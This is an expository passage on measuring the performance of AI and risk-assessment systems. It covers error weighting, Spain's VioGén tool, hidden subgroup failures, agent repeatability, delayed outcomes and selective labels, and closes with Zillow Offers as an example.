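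Net benefit is the number of dangerous cases found minus the number of false flags, with each false flag weighted by how harmful it is relative to missing a dangerous case. If a false flag counts 1/500 as much as a dangerous case found, the net benefit per 10,000 requests is 39.8 for the original AI, 80.2 for flagging everything and 93.0 for the cautious AI. Decision curve analysis repeats the calculation across a range of thresholds, so readers who would weight false flags differently can look up the result for their own weighting.

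### Who decides what a miss costs

The figure of 500 is invented, and people would argue about any replacement. The company pays for the clinician's time, while the patient suffers from a missed dangerous renewal. False flags also harm patients if they run out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for a call. Using the same figure for every miss counts a rash and a fatal haemorrhage as equally harmful.

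The clinic can often choose a system without deciding exactly how many false flags are as bad as one miss. If the number is below about 2.5, clearing everything does the least harm. The original AI is best between 2.5 and 16, the cautious AI between 16 and 1,782, and flagging everything above that. A doctor who says 100 and a patients' group that says 1,000 would both choose the cautious AI.

Comparing systems without stating how bad each kind of error is still weights the errors against each other. Choosing the system with the highest average accuracy treats a miss and a false flag as equally bad. Choosing by balanced accuracy treats one miss as being as bad as 99 false flags here, only because there are 99 safe requests for every dangerous one. Neither weighting would be easy to defend as a judgment about how much harm the errors do.

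When a public authority uses the system, the choice is political. In *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, a University of València report on Spanish risk-assessment tools, Martínez Garay (2025) argues that citizens are entitled to know which aims a tool puts first and what downsides its designers accepted. One of these tools is VioGén, where a danger the tool misses can end in a killing.

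### VioGén

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who has suffered violence from a partner or former partner will suffer more. It covers the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own tools. In the version police used until the recent overhaul, an officer answered 35 questions on topics such as weapons, jealousy and recent threats. A statistical formula, which the Interior Ministry keeps secret, turned the answers into one of five risk levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. The level determined the minimum protection she received, from advice and occasional calls up to a round-the-clock guard.

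Officers could raise the risk level that VioGén assigned but not lower it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites a 2014 study which found that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. This acceptance rate doesn't show whether the other 5% included the women in most danger.

Forensic doctors who filled in the same form often got a different result from the police. Martínez Garay obtained data on 117 such assessments from March 2021 to March 2022. The doctors reached the same risk level as the police in 45% of cases, a higher one in 34% and a lower one in 21%. Judges tend to request these assessments in doubtful or serious cases, so ordinary cases might show less disagreement. Still, doctors can interview the accused man and see the woman when she may be calmer than she was at the police station, and an officer who accepts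 the score can't know what those conversations would have added.

VioGén scores poorly on average accuracy. A 2016 study by Juan José López-Ossorio, who heads the ministry's research on gender violence, and colleagues followed 407 cases for three months, during which 20 women reported new violence. If a risk level of low or above counts as a flag, VioGén flagged 17 of those 20 cases and 179 of the other 387. It was right 55% of the time, whereas a tool that called every woman safe would have been right 95% of the time. But VioGén is the better choice if missing one case is worse than raising about 11 needless flags, and most people would surely say it is. According to official documents, the designers accepted many needless flags in order to miss fewer women.

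VioGén and the renewal AI had almost the same balanced accuracy in that study (69.4% and 69.5%), so this measure does not show that VioGén missed 15% of the dangerous cases while the renewal AI missed 60%.

### Killings after a low score

The most damaging evidence against VioGén comes from judicial reports on 98 killings of women by their partners. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* analysed these reports and found that VioGén had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk. In January 2022, police accepted a low score for Lobna Hemid, who lived near Madrid, and her husband killed her seven weeks later.

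VioGén's scores carried some information about which cases would end in a killing, even though 55 of the 98 victims came from the low bands. According to the same article, 83% of all active cases were in those bands, so about 81 of the victims should have come from them if the scores had no connection with killings.

Martínez Garay reports figures from earlier ministry research that allow a closer check. The last column below shows the average number of killings per year over ten years, divided by the average number of active cases.

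| Risk level | Average active cases, 2013–15 | Women killed, 2007–16 | Killings a year per 10,000 active cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 43,809 | 40 | 0.9 |
| Low | 13,200 | 24 | 1.8 |
| Medium | 2,861 | 13 | 4.5 |
| High | 124 | 4 | 32 |
| Extreme | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The two lowest risk levels account for 79% of these killings, but they also held 95% of the cases. The killing rate among cases rated medium risk or above was about five times the rate among those rated lower. With so many cases in the lower levels, most killings will come from there unless the rate in the higher levels is more than about 19 times as high. Even a tool that estimated every woman's risk perfectly might not produce a difference that large.

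The table is rough because the killings and the caseloads come from different years, the high-risk row is based on four deaths, and another 13 victims who had reported their partners have no recorded risk level. Police protection may also have prevented some killings at the higher levels. If so, the real difference in danger was larger than the table shows.

AlgorithmWatch describes a leaked judicial document showing that, of the 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their partners, 14 had a low or "non-specific" rating. Random scores would have produced about the same result, because 95% of cases were in the two lowest levels. A tool as informative as the one in the table could also have produced it, and 15 deaths are too few to tell the two apart.

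VioGén is still a poor detector of killings. If medium risk or above counts as a flag, it flagged 17 of the 81 killings in the table, a recall of 21%. The critics are right that most victims had a reassuring score. Their argument is weaker when they treat this as proof that the formula is faulty, because a better formula might not exist for an event this rare.

### What would settle the argument

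The most useful missing figure is the rate of killings and serious assaults at each risk level. Calculating it requires the number of women at each level, how long they stayed there, and how many were killed or seriously assaulted over the same years. The New York Times reports that partners or former partners had killed 247 women since 2007 after a VioGén assessment, and that the ministry declined to disclose the women's risk levels. The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that others involved a different partner. These objections are fair, but only the ministry has the dates and risk levels needed to test them.

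Those rates would show whether the levels rank women correctly by risk. Testing calibration would also require the ministry to publish the probability behind each label. The ministry says that about 8% of women at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk have reported further harm. Whether 14% should count as "low" depends on how one weighs the harms of different errors, which outcome data can't settle.

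Any tool can catch more future killings by flagging more women. A fair test of whether a different tool would do better therefore has each tool select the same number of women for protection, then counts how many of the later victims each selected. Officers working without a tool can be tested the same way.

Researchers also need to know how much protection reduces repeat violence. One ministry study compared protected women with 194 women who had no protection because police had closed their cases despite some assessed risk. The rate of repeat violence was 13.6% among the protected women and 38.7% among the unprotected women. However, the 194 cases had all been reopened because of a later report, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit.

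In 2019 the ministry added a second formula, the H scale, to detect a risk of very serious or lethal violence. In the data used to develop it, the scale flagged 81% to 84% of the killings and about 40% of the other cases. Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues estimated the effect of jailing every man with an alert. In 2024 about 11,000 cases carried one in an average month. Partners kill about 16 women a year who have previously reported them, and the scale would identify perhaps 13 of these. Jailing all the men would mean about 846 detentions for each killing prevented.

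That ratio is only a rough guide because it compares a monthly caseload with a yearly death toll, but the argument built on it is sound. Martínez Garay and colleagues consider extra police protection reasonable for all 11,000 cases but mass detention indefensible. A needless imprisonment is far worse than a needless patrol, so under the flagging rule, detention requires a much higher probability than protection does.

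### The ministry and its critics

The ministry mainly argues that VioGén should be judged by violence of all kinds, which the original formula predicts. According to government figures, repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. López-Ossorio told The New York Times that there would be more killings without the system. The fall is encouraging, but it includes the effects of other changes in Spanish policing and law over those years.

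Critics reply that preventing deaths is part of the job. AlgorithmWatch points out that the Istanbul Convention, a European treaty on violence against women, requires it. Some victims' groups say there should be no low rating, because reporting a violent man is itself dangerous. In effect, they want a much lower threshold. That would help only if the police had enough staff, and a police union says that some officers are already assigned more than 100 victims each.

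The ministry can hardly fault outside auditors for lacking data that it won't give them. According to BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, the ministry did not take up a 2018 offer of a free, confidential audit from Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of technology. Eticas then did an outside audit using interviews and public records. López-Ossorio dismissed it because it did not use VioGén's data, and he worries that an external audit could endanger the women on file. But Catalonia publishes anonymised records from its prison risk tool, which are at least as sensitive.

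### VioGén in 2025 and 2026

A new version, VioGén 2, has been running since October 2024, and a new police protocol took effect on 1 July 2025 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, 2025). The protocol abolished the negligible risk level. *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (Ministerio del Interior, 2025) lists 104,770 active cases at the end of October 2025, 85% of them at low risk. *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (Baena, 2026) reports 106,549 active cases at the end of August 2026, with 89,016 at low risk, 16,355 at medium, 1,157 at high and 21 at extreme. Cases with an alert for very serious or lethal violence had risen by 17% in a year, to 14,046.

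Changing the labels doesn't alter the arithmetic, because a single level still holds more than four-fifths of the cases, though it may satisfy those who thought "negligible" insulting to a frightened woman. In 2026 the regional government of Madrid asked for a thorough review of the questionnaires, pointing out that three of the last four women killed in the region since October 2025 had a low rating. But 89% of Madrid's active cases were at low risk that month, so even random scores would be expected to rate three or four of the four women as low risk. These deaths are therefore little evidence that a review is needed, though it may still be a good idea.

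Other criticism has less to do with the formula. Elia (2026) reports in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* that eight victims had restraining orders when they died. A court had already recognised a danger in those cases, and the failure came later in the process. Bolaños (2026) reports in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* that a prosecutor in the national office on violence against women considers VioGén 2 a good tool. However, the specialist units that assess victims are overloaded in some places and don't yet exist in others.

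The ministry also convenes a Fatal Cases Evaluation Board. The Ministerio del Interior's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence* describes the board as a way to share experience and improve protocols. Reading the files of women who died can reveal a missing question or a call that nobody made. To learn whether a low score indicates low risk, someone also has to count the women with the same score who came to no harm.

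## Failures hidden in subgroups and repeated runs

Recall is also an average, taken over all the dangerous cases. The cautious AI in the renewal example flags 95 of the 100 dangerous requests. Suppose six of the 100 come from patients who have recently become pregnant, and all five of the AI's misses are among them. The AI catches all 94 other dangerous requests but only one of these six, and its recall is still 95%.

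The same arithmetic applies to accuracy. If a system gets a share *A* of all cases right, and a group makes up a share *w* of the cases, the system's accuracy within that group can be as low as:

*[A − (1 − w)] / w*

If the formula gives a negative number, the lowest possible accuracy is zero. A system that is right 98% of the time could be wrong about everyone in a group that makes up 2% of its cases.

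Worst-group accuracy is a system's accuracy in the group where it is least accurate. Developers can also train a model to improve this measure. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, treats GroupDRO as the standard method for doing so. GroupDRO adjusts a model to reduce its error in the worst group instead of its average error. But both the measure and the training method need a list of groups, and hospitals often lack the records to make one.

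### Groups nobody recorded

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It means that the data contain unrecognised subsets of cases on which a model may perform differently. Their most worrying example was a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87, in line with published results, but a radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition.

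The model's AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUROC mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The model was worse at finding untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal.

Reviewing a system's errors can reveal hidden groups, but only if someone spots the pattern. Experts can also list the important groups in advance and label the test cases accordingly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a hip-fracture detector and found that recall was 98.1% overall but 90.0% for subtle fractures. This method works only for groups the experts think of.

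Software can also search for groups by clustering cases that the model represents similarly. In the chest X-rays, 17% of the collapsed lungs in a high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error cluster. On a set of bone X-rays, clustering did not separate the groups usefully. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason why clustering may miss some failures. Training teaches a model to ignore irrelevant differences between images, such as how a machine took them, so its internal features may not reflect a difference that is causing errors.

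Language models have weak spots of this kind, often on subjects that rarely appear in their training text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews evidence that training improves performance most on common facts and phrasing. In one study it cites, open-source models failed to predict about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant symptoms. In another, models often failed reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English that they solved in standard English. Newer models may have smaller gaps, but dividing a clinic's results by age and sex would not reveal a gap between dialects, which clinics are unlikely to record.

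### Simpson's paradox

An average can even rise while performance falls in every group. This is Simpson's paradox, and it happens when the mix of cases changes. For example, a renewal service might update its AI and at the same time start sending most complex requests straight to clinicians. The table shows how many of the AI's decisions were right in this example.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
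| Routine requests | 594 of 600 (99%) | 882 of 900 (98%) |
| Complex requests | 320 of 400 (80%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| All requests | 914 of 1,000 (91.4%) | 952 of 1,000 (95.2%) |

The updated AI is worse at both kinds of request, but its average accuracy is 3.8 points higher because it now handles mostly easy ones. With the old mix of requests, its accuracy would have been 86.8% (60% × 98% + 40% × 70%), 4.6 points lower than before the update. Sending complex requests to clinicians may well make the whole workflow safer, but that isn't evidence that the AI has improved.

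This correction is easy once someone has labelled the requests as routine or complex. Without those labels, the only visible change is the rise from 91.4% to 95.2%.

### Heart X-rays and electronics boards

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tried clustering on a much larger scale in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts using about 179,000 chest X-rays and tested it on another 22,281.

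Their method uses CLIP, a general-purpose image model, to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers describing its appearance. It then adds the heart model's prediction and sorts the X-rays into 15 groups with similar values. The researchers defined the groups using one set of images and measured performance on the separate test set. Sorting does not use the correct diagnosis, so a hospital could assign new X-rays to groups before anyone knows it. The researchers also checked which patient and image characteristics were unusually common in each group.

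| Test X-rays | Accuracy | Recall | Normal-sized hearts cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87% | 47% | 94% |
| Group associated with high BMI and men | 89% | 10% | 95% |
| Group associated with pacemakers | 76% | 77% | 76% |
| Group with mostly positive predictions | 61% | 98% | 2% |

In the group associated with heavy men, the model was slightly more accurate than average but missed nine in ten enlarged hearts. Most people in the group had normal-sized hearts, and the model was usually right about those.

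The model's recall was 48% for all men and 47% for morbidly obese patients, about the same as for everyone, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it fails heavy men in general. High BMI was common in the failing group but evidently does not define it. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that clinicians themselves assess patients with these characteristics. Their figures better support another of their suggestions, sorting each new X-ray into a group and warning the clinician if the model does badly on that group.

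The method probably also exaggerates some of the gaps. Because it sorts partly by the model's predictions, it can group together X-rays that the model classified as positive, and that group will have high recall whatever the patients are like. A group of mostly negative predictions will have low recall for the same reason. AUROC, which does not depend on a single threshold, differed significantly from the rest of the data in only one of the 15 groups. Adjusting the threshold for the affected group might therefore catch some of the missed cases.

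The researchers also used GroupDRO to retrain the model on the pacemaker group. Balanced accuracy on X-rays showing pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. This gain is promising but could easily be due to chance, because only 200 test X-rays had reliable pacemaker labels.

The subgroup that fails can also be a type of question. *BoardSafety* (Yang, Wang and Liu, 2026) tested six small language models on whether operations were safe for particular electronics boards. For example, a 9-volt supply suits one Arduino board but exceeds the 5.5-volt limit of another. Of the 298 scenarios, 41 left out a fact needed to decide, so the right answer was that there was not enough information.

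The best model, Gemma-3-12B, scored 69.1% when it had the manufacturers' rules and had to set out its reasoning in steps. Always answering "unsafe" would have scored 48.3%. But Gemma got only 8 of the 41 underspecified scenarios right, or 19.5%. Without those scenarios, it would have scored 77%. Larger models may be much better at noticing missing facts, but the average would still depend on how many such cases a test includes.

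Yang and colleagues also wrote 15 pairs of scenarios, with a value just inside the limit in one scenario and just outside it in the other. Gemma got 63% of these scenarios right, but got both right in only 4 of the 15 pairs. A model that always answered "unsafe" would get half the scenarios right but none of the pairs.

### False alarms

Anyone who divides data into enough groups will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a system is 90% accurate for every kind of patient, and a hospital checks it in groups of ten cases. About 7% of the groups will have seven or fewer correct answers. If the hospital checks 20 groups, there is a 77% chance that at least one will look this bad.

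Confidence intervals show how uncertain a result from a small group is. Recall was 10% in the group associated with heavy men, with a margin of about ten points either way, which implies that the group contained only about 35 X-rays of enlarged hearts. Even the top of that range, about 20%, is less than half the overall recall of 47%.

Checking many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm, a problem known as multiple comparisons. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If they run 15 independent tests and no real differences exist, they have a 54% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 15 tests the threshold falls to 0.33%. After Bissoto and colleagues applied this correction, recall still differed significantly in seven of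 their 15 groups.

The stricter threshold makes real failures harder to detect, especially in small groups. A hospital that finds no significant difference among 30 pregnant patients has learned very little about whether the system is safe for them.

When someone defines a group after looking at the errors, correcting for the number of tests can't make the group's result fully reliable. If five missed patients are all left-handed, an analyst can define a left-handed group with very low recall. The remedy is to settle the definition first and then test it on fresh data. Bissoto and colleagues did this by forming the groups on one set of images and measuring performance on another. However, the 10% figure is the lowest recall of the 15, so it probably reflects some bad luck as well as poor performance. Another set of X-rays, preferably from a different hospital, would give a fairer estimate.

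They also tested the method on X-rays to which they had added two artificial marks linked to the diagnosis. The method separated all four combinations of marks, so it can find groups that exist, at least when the differences are large. With real patients, the groups depended on which version of CLIP the researchers used. A version trained on biomedical images gave similar performance gaps, but none of the groups was linked to BMI. Instead, they found a group of older patients for whom recall was 17%.

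Suspicious results in a group are a reason to collect more cases, and perhaps to have clinicians check that group in the meantime, because a false alarm usually does much less harm than a missed failure.

### The same task, run again

AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using software tools, may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund on three attempts and refuses the identical request on two. An agent that fails at random can have the same average accuracy as one that always fails the same tasks.

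Their measure of outcome consistency distinguishes agents that fail on the same tasks every time from agents that fail at random. They run each task several times and calculate the share of successes, *p*. The score is the average of *(2p − 1)²* over all tasks. It is 1 if each task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds exactly half the time. The table compares two hypothetical agents that are both right 90% of the time, and assumes that random failures are independent.

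| | Fails one run in ten on every task | Always fails the same tenth of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of eight successes in a row on a random task | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |
| Patients who meet an error in 12 monthly renewals | 72% | 10% |
| Average errors for each affected patient | 1.7 | 12 |

Rabanser and colleagues argue that failures are easier to manage when they recur on the same tasks, because developers can identify those tasks and add safeguards. This holds only once someone knows which tasks fail. If the failures fall on a hidden group, the same patients get the wrong answer every month without anyone knowing why.

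Random failures affect more people but are easier to expose. If the agent that fails at random handles a yes-or-no request twice, its answers will differ in 18% of cases, which a clinician could review, and both will be wrong in only 1%. Running the other agent twice would not expose its failures.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of general research questions, and τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Outcome consistency was low for every model. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability, which also covered how well agents handled rephrased requests and predicted their own success, improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps partly because failing a task every time also counts as consistent. The study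 used only 26 of the customer-service tasks and one software set-up for each benchmark, so agents might do better with other set-ups.

Agents on other tests fall between the two extremes. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 73 aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit, running each emergency three times. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 59.4% of runs and Qwen3.7 Max in 58.9%. At those rates, a model would succeed in all three runs on about 21% of tasks if its failures were purely random, and on about 59% if it always failed the same tasks. Gemini succeeded in all three runs on 42.5% of tasks and Qwen on 50.7%. But Qwen, the more repeatable model, broke a safety rule in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Gemini. Repeatability is worth measuring, but evaluators also need to check what the agent did.

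The way a developer counts repeated runs can greatly change the headline figure. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and scheduling problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 39.6% of its runs on the 32 easy tasks. It solved 18 of them (56%) at least once in three runs, but only seven (22%) all three times. Counting tasks solved at least once can also hide differences between agents. In *AM-Bench* (2026), which gives agents incomplete or ambiguous instructions, two models each solved 49.0% of one set of tasks at least once, but one solved 31.3% in all three runs and the other 25.5%.

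Repeating an identical task is still an easier test than real work, where the details change each time. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports how often agents completed all ten variants of a business task, each with different records and values. Agents using a text terminal had about the same overall success rate as agents using a web browser. But with GPT-5.4, the terminal agent completed all ten variants for 45.5% of task types, compared with 15.2% for the browser agent. With two Claude models, the browser agent was more consistent.

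Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately unless accuracy is near perfect, and the agents they tested were far from that. Some people object that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway, and this objection will get stronger as agents improve. At 99.9% accuracy, even an agent that fails at random has a 99.2% chance of eight successes in a row. Whether that is good enough depends on how many people use the agent and what happens when it fails.

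### Small shares of very large user bases

A service that failed 0.1% of 800 million users would fail 800,000 people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). That month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress in a given week.

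| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added. The numbers are based on signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. If ChatGPT had handled everyone in the suicide row badly and everyone else perfectly, it would still have served 99.85% of its users well.

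Estimates this small are sensitive to measurement error, as OpenAI acknowledges. If its detection software wrongly flagged 0.05% of users as suicidal, those errors would account for 400,000 people, a third of the estimated total. The software will also miss some people who are in danger, so the true number could be higher or lower.

How well ChatGPT responds to these users is harder to establish. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader found that the new version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, so the 9% failure rate cannot be applied to 1.2 million people. The company estimates that unsatisfactory responses in such conversations fell by 65% in actual use, but it does not give the rate before or after.

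A 65% reduction could mean that the rate of unsatisfactory responses fell from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people had one such conversation a week, about 42,000 would still get an unsatisfactory response in the first case and about 4,200 in the second. Even a published rate would need a wide margin of error, because the clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

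## Outcomes that arrive late or never

Nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing which decisions failed. A borrower may take a year to default, and a patient may take months to notice that a drug is damaging their kidneys. Until then, the organisation's records show nothing wrong. Outcome delay is the time between a decision and the moment anyone can know its result. It differs from late input data, which can make the decision itself worse.

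For decisions made at the same time, the visible failure rate is the true failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that have appeared so far. If 5% of decisions fail and 40% of those failures have appeared, the visible rate is 2%.

The problem is larger for a growing service because most of its decisions are recent. Suppose a renewal service makes 1,000 decisions in its first month, 2,000 in its second and 4,000 in its third, and 5% of each month's decisions fail. Of these failures, 10% are known one month after the decision, 40% after two months and all after three. The table shows the failures known when the oldest decisions are three months old.

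| Month of decision | Decisions | Failures | Share visible | Visible failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| Second | 2,000 | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Third | 4,000 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Total | 7,000 | 350 | 31% | 110 |

A dashboard that divides visible failures by decisions shows 1.6%, less than a third of the true rate. If the service had made the same number of decisions every month instead of growing, half of the failures would be visible and the dashboard would show 2.5%.

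The figure also rises when growth stops. If the service levels off at 4,000 decisions a month and the dashboard covers the latest three months, the figure rises to 2.0% a month later and 2.5% the month after that. The decisions are no worse, but a manager would probably blame the rise on whatever had changed recently.

A real deterioration could be hard to see. If the failure rate among the third month's decisions had doubled to 10%, there would be 200 more failures, but only 20 of them would be visible so far, and the dashboard would show 1.9% instead of 1.6%.

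### Comparing decisions of the same age

The simplest remedy is to group decisions into monthly cohorts and compare the cohorts at the same age. In the example, 0.5% of each cohort has visibly failed one month after the decision. If the true failure rate had doubled in the third month, that cohort's figure would be 1.0%, a gap that chance would almost never produce with 4,000 decisions. The researchers who tracked merged code changes for 30 days applied the same principle by giving the AI agents' changes and the human ones equal time to fail.

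Comparing cohorts shows whether new decisions are worse than old ones, but the newest cohort's visible failure rate of 0.5% is still far below its true rate. An analyst who knows the usual pattern of delay can correct for this by dividing the number of visible failures by the share that should have appeared by now. Twenty visible failures divided by 10% gives an estimate of 200, or 5% of the newest cohort. Dividing by such a small share magnifies the chance variation in the count, so this estimate is less precise than the one for the oldest cohort, even though the newest has four times as many decisions. The estimate is also wrong if the pattern of delay has changed. For example, if a new complaints form revealed failures sooner, the latest decisions would look worse than they were.

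Survival methods combine cohorts of different ages. Statisticians use them in medical studies, where patients join at different times and many are still alive when the study ends. The Kaplan–Meier method works out the share of decisions that fail in each month of age, using only the decisions old enough to have reached that month:

- In the first month after a decision, 35 of 7,000 fail visibly, or 0.50%.
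- Two cohorts have reached a second month. Of their 2,985 decisions with no failure so far, 45 fail, or 1.51%.
- One cohort has reached a third month. Of its 980 remaining decisions, 30 fail, or 3.06%.

Multiplying the shares that survive each month gives 0.9950 × 0.9849 × 0.9694, or 95%. The estimated failure rate is therefore 5%, whereas the dashboard showed 1.6% from the same records.

The method assumes that newer decisions will fail at the same rate as older ones, and that people who can no longer be tracked are no more likely than others to have had a failure. The second assumption is wrong if patients leave the service after a bad reaction. The method also cannot detect failures that take longer to appear than the time since the oldest decision. Utah's automated renewals began in January 2026, so no analysis could yet show harms that take a year to develop.

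### Outcomes that the decision prevents

Waiting doesn't help when the decision prevents anyone from seeing the outcome. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used this example in *The Selective Labels Problem*, which gives the problem its name. Lenders have the same problem, since they never find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people are trying to improve.

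Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records. The judge also sees which of them came to court with a relative or an employer, but nobody records this. She releases the 600 who did and jails the other 400. Among those she releases, 60 (10%) miss their court date. If she had released the other 400 as well, 160 of them (40%) would have missed theirs, but nobody finds this out.

A tool trained on the released defendants would give all 1,000 a 10% risk of missing their court date. It would look perfectly calibrated when tested on the same kind of data, and its prediction that a defendant will return would be right 90% of the time. If the court then used it to release everyone, 220 people would miss their court date and the prediction would be right only 78% of the time. Testing on a million released defendants wouldn't reveal the problem, because the judge would have selected all of them in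 the same way. This is why *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring what deciders know but do not record makes evaluations misleading.

The bias can also hide that a tool is too cautious. If a tool wrongly rates a group as dangerous and judges follow it, the group's members stay in jail and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. A lender can likewise refuse good customers for years without its measured accuracy falling.

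Selective labels can cause problems even if the judge has no private information. Standard corrections give extra weight to released defendants who resemble the jailed ones. These corrections work only if every kind of defendant has some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because the defendants whom judges find easiest to jail never appear in the data.

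### Recovering part of the missing evidence

A lender can estimate the missing outcomes by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it refuses 4,000 applicants, then picks 200 of them at random and lends to them anyway. If 40 default, it can estimate that about 20% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, give or take five or six percentage points. This estimate is valid even if the loan officers relied on information they didn't record. The lender may be willing to accept the losses on those 40 loans. A court could hardly release a random sample of people it considered violent. It could limit the random releases to borderline cases, but the results would then apply only to those cases.

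Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers can provide similar evidence without an experiment. Suppose a court assigns cases to two judges at random, so their caseloads are alike. Out of every 100 defendants, the lenient judge releases 90, and 15 of them miss their court date. The strict judge releases 60, and 8 of them miss theirs. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, the 30 extra people released account for 7 missed dates, a rate of about 23%. The comparison doesn't show how the 10 defendants jailed by even the lenient judge would have behaved if released.

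Lakkaraju and colleagues used such differences to compare people with algorithms, in a method they call contraction. The analyst starts with the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 30 whom the algorithm rates as riskiest. That leaves 60, the number the strict judge released. If five of these 60 missed their court date, compared with eight of the strict judge's 60, the algorithm's selection was better. However, the algorithm benefits from the lenient judge's work, because she has already detained ten people whom it might have released. The comparison is therefore good evidence for using the algorithm after a human screen, but weaker evidence for using it alone. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) also relied on differences in judges' leniency to evaluate an algorithm for bail decisions.

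When neither approach is possible, an analyst can still calculate bounds. Of the 1,000 defendants in the example, 60 are known to have missed court and 400 have missing outcomes. If everyone were released, the rate of missed court dates would be between 6%, if all 400 returned, and 46%, if none did. Assuming that the jailed defendants were between one and five times as likely to miss court as the released ones narrows the range to between 10% and 26%. The true figure in the example is 22%. Even the wider range can settle some decisions, since a court that would tolerate no more than 5% can rule out releasing everyone.

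*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to whether an algorithm could improve on human decisions. When the people deciding have seen information that the algorithm lacks, the method gives a range of answers. An exact answer requires assuming that the recorded information accounts for who was selected, and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. A single published accuracy figure for cases like these usually depends on both assumptions.

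### Zillow Offers

Delayed outcomes caused serious trouble for the American property company Zillow, even though it had plenty of data and could eventually see the result of each purchase. Through its Zillow Offers programme, the company bought homes and resold them, relying on forecasts of their resale prices. A purchase could look fine for months until the home was resold and Zillow learned it had paid too much.

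In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million because it had paid more for homes in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It expected another $240 million to $265 million in losses in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. The company closed its home-buying programme and cut a quarter of its workforce.

Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. Even if every home it sold was also bought that quarter, more than two-thirds of the purchases still had no resale price. Zillow's write-down came to about $31,000 per home bought, but a chart of profits on completed sales would have left out most of the homes responsible for it.

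Zillow recorded the losses before all those homes had sold, by comparing what it had paid with newer estimates of their value. Other organisations can also use early signs while outcomes are still unknown, for instance by counting missed payments before a borrower defaults. These signs are useful only if they predict the final outcome well, and Zillow's difficulty was that it could not predict prices well enough.

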